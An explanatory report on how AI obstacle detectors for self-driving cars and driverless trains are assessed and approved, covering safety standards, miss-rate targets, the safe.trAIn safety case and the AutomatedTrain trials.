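ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers turn the hazard into a requirement for the detector, such as finding people in dark clothing at 31 metres or more on wet streets at dusk. They then check whether the training data include enough examples of these conditions. If only 300 of the 200,000 pedestrians in the training images wore dark clothes at dusk, that shortage could explain late detections, and adding more such images could reduce them. The engineers also need test images that were not used in training. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a late detection would support a failure rate below 1 percent in these conditions.

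UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole safety case. The company states a claim, for example that the car can stop for pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, and links it to the test results and the speed limit. It must also consider what would prove the claim wrong. Suppose the company's argument depends on the car detecting at most 1 percent of such pedestrians too late, but the fleet's logs show 3 percent. The claim then fails, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the car or the argument.

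That early warning is valuable, but the logs show only late detections. To find complete misses, the company must have people or a different sensor system check a sample of the recordings. The standards help engineers ask for this evidence, but the figures of 31 metres and 1 percent come from the company.

### Should the rules set a detection threshold?

Critics of this approach can point out that two manufacturers may choose different figures and both gain approval. One might accept that its car misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk, while the other might accept one in 10,000. Under the 1958 agreement, approval in one country lets a manufacturer sell the car in the others, so it could look for the most lenient authority. A passenger or police officer would have no published figure to judge the car by.

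Regulators deliberately chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). One argument for this approach is that the rules have to cover vehicles ranging from motorway trucks to city robotaxis. Seeing 46 metres ahead is enough at 60 km/h but far too little at 130 km/h. A threshold for cameras may also make no sense for radar, and manufacturers might tune their systems to pass a known test. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an authority still has to review the evidence, so the manufacturer does not simply approve its own figures.

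EU rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, show how hard it is to write a useful test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the car to stop for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. This is far more specific than the UN rules. But the manufacturer specifies the object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. On a literal reading, a system that cannot detect a toddler could therefore be tested with an older child, unless the authority objects. The authority also sets the criteria for passing.

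Even a perfect result of eight stops in eight independent trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with missing almost one object in three. A track test can reveal a gross failure, such as a car that cannot detect objects over the edge of a ramp, but it cannot show that misses are rare. The regulators are right on this point, and a longer list of tests would not replace a safety case.

Their argument is weaker against a duty to disclose. Without setting the threshold, a rule could require every manufacturer to state, for its own top speed, at what distance its car detects pedestrians and how often it misses them in daylight, darkness and rain. Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers to declare a detection distance. If they also stated miss rates in the same form, authorities could compare safety cases and spot lenient approvals more easily.

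## How would a driverless train's obstacle detection be approved?

Railways also have no official limit on how many people an obstacle detector may miss. They have strict numerical limits for dangerous technical failures, but a supplier would have to relate a neural network's misses to those limits or find another way to show that the train is safe enough. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) found that neither European specifications nor national regulations covered detectors on board trains. A supplier therefore has to derive the requirements from general safety law.

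### Why metros could do without AI vision

Driverless metros avoid most of the problem because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off the track. The international safety standard for such systems, IEC 62267, covers trains on an exclusive guideway, meaning a track that no other traffic shares or crosses. Nuremberg's driverless metro has no platform doors, so sensors in the stations detect anyone who falls from the platform.

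These sensors have a much easier task than a camera on a train. They watch a few metres of track from a fixed position and do not have to tell a person from a suitcase, because nothing except a train should be there. Engineers can also make such a sensor fail safely. The receiver of a light barrier normally receives a continuous beam, and the train is stopped if that beam is lost, whether because a person is in the way, the lamp has broken or a cable has been cut. A camera system can miss a person without giving any sign that it has failed.

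Railways cannot do this on open lines. Germany's main network alone has about 33,000 km of line, so fencing both sides would take about 66,000 km of fence. Rosić and colleagues report that most European infrastructure managers consider complete fencing too expensive to be feasible, and that existing fences do not keep every obstacle out. A tree can fall across a fence, and every level crossing needs a gap in it. On European railways, 250 to 300 people die at level crossings each year, and moving trains kill over 600 more elsewhere, not counting suicides.

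### Three ways to accept a risk

In the EU, Regulation 402/2013 sets out the common safety method for risk assessment, which applies to every significant change to the railway. Using software instead of a driver to detect obstacles is clearly a significant change. The company proposing the change lists the hazards and shows, in one of three ways, that each risk is acceptable.

| Method | What the company has to show | Difficulty for a learned detector |
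|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows a recognised standard that controls the hazard | Rail has no such standard for AI perception |
| Reference system | The new system is at least as safe as a similar one, proven in similar conditions | The obvious candidate is the driver, whose miss rate is unknown |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated frequency and severity of accidents are acceptable | The estimate needs a credible miss rate |

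Since 2015, the regulation has included numerical design targets for explicit risk estimation. If a technical function's failure can lead directly to an accident that typically kills several people, the failure may occur at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If the accident typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in 10 million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A company may use a less strict figure if it can show that this preserves the existing level of safety.

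An independent assessment body then checks how the company applied the method and whether the results support its conclusions. The assessors must not have helped to design the system. They write a report, but the company has to declare that it has all the hazards under control. The European Union Agency for Railways or a national authority decides whether to authorise the vehicle.

The design targets are expressed as failures per hour, but a detector can miss a person only when one is there. A train that averages 50 km/h and meets one real obstacle every 100,000 km, as in the earlier example, would meet one every 2,000 hours.

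| Limit | Average time between misses | Share of obstacles the detector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of encounters | 200,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10 million hours | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 billion hours | 1 in 500,000 |

By the rule of three, supporting the figure in the last row would take 1.5 million independent encounters without a miss, far more than any railway could stage. Both targets might also apply to the same detector, because hitting a trespasser usually kills one person but hitting a lorry can derail the train.

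It is debatable whether the targets should apply to every missed obstacle. They concern failures that lead directly to an accident, but on a fast line the train often could not have stopped in time even if it had detected the obstacle. The miss is then not the main cause of the collision, although it means that a person on the track gets no warning from the horn.

### Why integrity levels fit a learned detector badly

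Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 4 function must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and a SIL 1 function less than one per 100,000 hours. The standard EN 50126 describes the safety process from the first concept until the system leaves service, while EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and EN 50716 covers software.

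These rates apply to random faults, such as a worn-out chip. Engineers cannot calculate a rate for software design mistakes this way, so the standards require stricter working methods at higher levels. At SIL 4, for instance, independent testers check the software, and developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it.

In a learned detector, the requirement to detect a person at 300 metres cannot be traced to particular lines of code, because the detector's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that its network acquired from training images. Even if a reviewer finds no mistake in the program that runs the network, the network could still overlook people in dark coats. A certified computer can ensure that the network's calculations are performed correctly, but their result may still be wrong.

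The software used to train the detector adds another difficulty. In *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, its final report on a German research project, TÜV NORD points out that these training tools, rather than a programmer, create the detector's behaviour from examples. An error in the tools can therefore cause an error in the detector that is hard to find.

Existing standards give little guidance on approving a detector that uses machine learning. EN 50126 does not yet address machine learning, and EN 50716 describes its challenges only in general terms in an annex (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*). Rosić and colleagues would require the detector's equipment to reach the same safety integrity level (SIL) as other control devices on the train, but they cite standards that advise against using AI above SIL 1. A low miss rate is not enough, because Regulation 402/2013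 also requires companies to control design mistakes through recognised processes.

The detector in the first row of the table would miss an obstacle once in 200,000 hours, which is within the numerical range for SIL 1. It still would not qualify as a SIL 1 device, because its misses are not random faults and the prescribed working methods do not cover how it was trained.

### What Rosić and colleagues require of a detector

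Rosić and colleagues argue that an obstacle detector must be at least as safe as a train driver, because the basic objective of the EU's Railway Safety Directive is to preserve the existing level of safety. They see no strong case for requiring more, since European railways have been getting safer anyway.

However, the law does not define how to determine the existing level, and accident statistics are a poor guide. They leave out near misses, count a collision as a failure even if the driver braked early and prevented something worse, and group very different obstacles together.

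Rosić and colleagues therefore combined Danish safety data for 2019 with a survey of 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years of experience. Denmark recorded 13 serious and 186 minor accidents involving obstacles, and more than 1,200 dangerous events without an accident. The table shows what the Serbian drivers remembered from their careers.

| Obstacle | Collisions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
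| Person (including suicides) | 53 | 255 |
| Level crossing | 69 | 217 |
| Object that endangers the train | 27 | 54 |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 |
| Another train | 7 | 6 |

The analysis depends on several rough assumptions. Most drivers could give only approximate frequencies for near misses. National statistics do not record near misses with large animals, so Rosić and colleagues took the Serbian ratio of about two near misses per collision and applied it to Denmark. They also assumed that half of Denmark's minor collisions with objects involved small objects and half involved large animals.

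The result is a list of obstacles with the reaction each requires, rather than a permitted miss rate. An empty box needs no reaction. A train should slow down for thick branches and stop for a landslide, using the emergency brake if necessary. For a person on the track, it should sound the horn and possibly slow down, then stop if the person cannot get clear. It should warn someone beside the track and keep monitoring them. Where a detector cannot match the driver, another device may take over. For example, sensors that detect slipping wheels could replace the driver's view of wet leaves.

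The detector therefore has to classify what it finds. Railways traditionally treat a doubtful case as the worst case, but a train that braked hard for every box would hardly be usable. Rosić and colleagues also warn that emergency braking can derail a train, and that restarting takes much longer with no staff aboard.

The list is more useful than the frequencies. More than 93 percent of the events with moving obstacles ended without a collision, but not always because of the driver. Someone who runs across 200 metres ahead of a train may count as a near miss even if the driver does nothing. The accident analysis cited by Tagiew and Balaji suggests that drivers avoid only about 12 percent of collisions. A railway that used 93 percent as the benchmark for a detector would overestimate how many collisions drivers prevent, because that figure includes cases where people got out of the way themselves.

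Rosić and colleagues suggest introducing the detector at GoA3 and training it through widespread operation until it reaches SIL 4. This is risky because no driver watches the track at GoA3, so the detector would replace the driver before it was proven. Recording while a driver drives, as in the Berlin S-Bahn trial, would provide much of the same data without that risk.

### Equal to a driver, better, or whatever the total risk allows?

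The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), a federal research body, has done much of the research on the human benchmark. At the end of 2020, it began a study of what automated trains must achieve to be at least as safe as trains with drivers. Its ATO-Sense project measured drivers' reactions in simulators. According to Tagiew and Balaji, a German specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, was awaiting publication as of April 2025.

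The safe.trAIn project, which was set up to develop a safety case for a driverless regional train, aimed for a detector that is "overall as good as driver". In an April 2025 keynote on the project, Zeller translated this into a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, which means missing at most one in 100 of the obstacles it should detect. The figure comes from ATO-Risk, another DZSF project, "and further analysis", but the keynote does not show how it was derived. The simulator data do not show how many obstacles drivers missed, so it is unclear whether a 1 percent miss rate is better or worse than a real driver's.

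The word "overall" also allows a detector to make up for weakness in one condition with strength in another. A detector that found everyone at 200 metres, day and night, might be better overall but would fall short of drivers' daytime median of 240 metres in the German field experiments.

Supporters of a stricter standard can argue that a software flaw affects every train that runs it, while a tired driver affects only one. Rosić and colleagues also note that after an accident, attention would turn from the driver to the people who designed and approved the system. The public may also expect more than a driver's formal duty. Zeller's keynote cites a German operating rule that drivers must prevent harm from the train, and describes protecting people on the track as probably necessary for public acceptance. The counterargument is that waiting for a much better detector could delay one that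 already prevents more collisions than drivers do.

A third view is that only the total risk matters. Suppose a network would have 100 collisions if drivers never reacted, and drivers prevent 12 of them. If closing level crossings reduced the 100 to 88, the railway could remove the drivers, install no detector and still have 88 collisions, as before. The GAME principle (a French abbreviation), which Rosić and colleagues apply, would arguably allow this because it requires the new system to be "globally at least equivalent".

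Few people would accept such a trade, because anyone at a remaining crossing would be in more danger than today. But considering total risk has an advantage over comparing the detector with a driver, because slower trains or better crossings may save more lives than a better camera. The most defensible rule would combine the two. The detector would have to match the driver separately in daylight, darkness and fog, at speeds where stopping is possible, and the line as a whole would have to be no more dangerous than before. To measure this, a railway would need to record the train's reactions as well as its detections. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposes a measure of this kind.

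### How safe.trAIn argues that a train is safe

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß). The project's safety case is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. It divides the claim that the detector is safe into smaller claims, until each one is specific enough to support with evidence.

Zeller and Schnitzer describe how the project used a list of 22 known weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels in the training data. Engineers work out what each weakness could mean for this train, then set a checkable requirement and choose a test or remedy. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates this with the track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. If annotators sometimes marked the neighbouring track by mistake, the network could learn to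 look for people on the wrong one. A requirement might therefore limit the share of wrong labels in a sample that other people check.

The operational design domain comes first, because engineers derive the requirements and tests from it. If it leaves out snow, nobody will test the detector in snow. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the project developed a systematic method for describing weather, infrastructure and other conditions, and this method became the specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004.

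The engineers then check whether the images cover this domain, whether the labels are right, and whether the training and test images are separate. After training, they measure how many obstacles the detector misses in a set of scenarios and how much small changes to an image affect the result.

They also examine what the network relies on. One test checked whether it had learned the concepts of a person on the rails and a vehicle on the rails. The two concepts got identical scores, which Zeller's keynote interprets as a sign that the network was relying on something the two scenes have in common. If that was the rails around the obstacle, the network could do worse when the surroundings look different. Zeller concedes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

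The design combines cameras with lidar, and learned software with conventional algorithms, to make up for mistakes by a single detector. It also finds the track both in the camera image and on a digital map. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), a study of freight trains, likewise uses independent channels to make a detection failure less likely. Relying on several channels means the safety case also needs evidence that they rarely fail together.

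Monitors check the system while the train is running. One of them, PROWL, compares parts of the image with stored examples of everything the train should expect and marks whatever doesn't match as unknown. In the project's examples, it found a shopping trolley and a signal box, which weren't on the list of expected objects. It can also mark a person as unknown when their pose hides the features it looks for, which is still better than missing the person. But it can have trouble separating an unknown object from the background, and it needs its own computing time.

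### What remains unproven

Zeller and Schnitzer describe ways to deal with 17 of the 22 weaknesses. They consider another, a change in what counts as an obstacle, irrelevant because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had solved the remaining four.

| Weakness | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Synthetic training and test data | Proof that results on artificial images hold for real ones |
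| Unusual situations | A reliable way to find them and to recognise them during operation |
| Uncertainty | Evidence that the system knows when it may be wrong; the project did not work on this |
| Changing data | A tested monitor that notices when real conditions drift away from the training data |

The four gaps affect the central claim about misses, so the count of 17 out of 22 makes the work look more complete than it is. Developers depend on artificial obstacles to test the 1 percent target, and without the missing proof, even thousands of successful simulations are only weak evidence that the detector meets it. The remaining misses are also likely to involve unusual situations, which the project had no reliable way to find.

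The list may be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend adding to it when a particular use reveals another weakness, so an assessor cannot just check the 22 already listed.

### Where experts have to decide

Many steps that look like measurements depend on human judgement. Suppose 2 percent of the training images have wrong labels. Nobody can calculate how many more collisions this would cause, so somebody has to decide whether 2 percent is acceptable. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend leaving such decisions to a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. Experts also have to interpret some of the data checks, including three-dimensional histograms that show how regular the data are. A railway expert and a perception expert then work together to review whether the system does the right thing for the right reason.

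An independent assessor then has to review these judgements. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both examined AI safety measures and an example safety case for safe.trAIn. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle, but found the evidence less mature than for conventional software. The project would have to apply its methods more thoroughly in many places, above all to prove that its safety measures work. It also had not examined whether the training tools were suitable.

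The detector did not reach its required range of 600 metres either. Even with that range, a train braking at 0.8 m/s² could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 110 km/h or less.

TÜV NORD expects assessments of AI systems to rely less on checking against rules and more on individual expert judgement. This is hard to avoid while the standards are missing, but it makes approvals less predictable, because two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. They could also share a bias, such as judging misses by how dangerous they seem, as Müller's lay participants tended to do. Setting thresholds before seeing the results would help, because a team that has spent three years on a detector may otherwise find reasons to accept whatever performance the detector achieves.

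Other suppliers face much the same questions, because driverless trains typically rely on machine learning to interpret their surroundings (Thomas and Conrad, 2025, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*).

### AutomatedTrain at 40 km/h

Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented a self-driving Siemens Mireo train on 8 September 2026 at a site of the freight railway HVLE in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). The presentation was part of their AutomatedTrain project, which the German government had supported with about €42 million since July 2023.

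The Mireo starts on command, tests its own systems and reports to the control centre whether it is ready. It then drives from its parking position to a platform, where it can switch from GoA4 to GoA2 so that a driver can take over. It can also return to the siding and park itself. Cameras and other sensors scan for obstacles, and the software compares what they detect with a digital map so that it does not mistake a mast for a person. If something is on the track, the train can sound its horn, brake or inform the control centre.

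Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook for the InnoTrans trade fair, lists the safeguards for the test runs. The train ran in a protected environment, at the Wildenrath test centre and in Spandau, at no more than 40 km/h. The track had the European Train Control System (ETCS), and a safety driver was on board. A second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, tested a Bosch obstacle detector on its normal network, but only in shadow mode, where the software does not control the train.

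In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the head of the company's rail infrastructure business says the project "demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". This claim goes beyond what the tests showed, because the train drove itself only in a protected environment, and the one on the open network only recorded data. The project does show that the parts work together, from starting up the train to braking for an obstacle, which is a real achievement. Neither Siemens nor the handbook reports how many obstacles the train met, missed or falsely detected.

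TÜV Süd, the project's independent assessor, examined the system architecture and requirements in phases 1 to 5 of the EN 50126 process, which run from the first concept to dividing the requirements among the system's parts. Design, manufacture, integration, validation and acceptance come later. The partners built and tested a prototype, but a favourable assessment of its requirements does not show that the detector meets them.

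Some of the equipment for a commercial train is also missing. The project specified a safe on-board computer powerful enough for obstacle detection, but others still have to develop it. The project built the diagnostic system for faulty sensors only as a laboratory prototype. Siemens describes the results as groundwork for standards and later approval.

Even an approved train could not use most of the German network. The system relies on ETCS, which covered less than 2 percent of the network in 2025, according to the rail association Allianz pro Schiene (cited in Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA*, 2026). In the same article, the head of OTIV, a Belgian supplier that works with Deutsche Bahn, says an enormous amount of work remains on authorisations and regulations.

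Approval is more realistic for depot journeys than for a whole line. At only 40 km/h, a detector does not have to spot obstacles 600 metres ahead, and the railway can control who enters the area. But staff regularly cross the tracks in a depot, so the detector has far more opportunities to miss someone. Siemens plans to continue in depots with RemODtrAIn, which combines obstacle detection with remote driving.

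### Has any open main line approved AI obstacle detection?

The closest example is probably Rio Tinto's AutoHaul in Western Australia, whose driverless trains have carried iron ore since 2018. They travel long distances outdoors, but through a region where very few people live. Zeller's keynote classifies both AutoHaul and driverless metros as constrained environments. Approval there is therefore weak evidence that software could replace a driver on a line through towns and villages, where people cross the tracks every day.

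Chinese high-speed trains have run automatically at up to 350 km/h since 2019, as Boursorama's article mentions, but a driver stays in the cab to monitor the train, so this is closer to GoA2 than to driverless operation. High-speed lines also have no level crossings.

Zeller's keynote listed no available product for driverless operation on open networks in April 2025. The keynote came from a company that would like to sell such a product and has little reason to overlook one. A smaller approval, for instance for a freight yard outside Europe, could still exist.

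Copenhagen may provide the next major test. The operator DSB has ordered 226 driverless trains for the S-bane and aims for full driverless operation in 2033, with deliveries continuing until 2040, according to Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026). The S-bane has its own tracks without level crossings, so detecting obstacles will be easier than on an ordinary regional line, but someone still has to supply the detector and get it approved.
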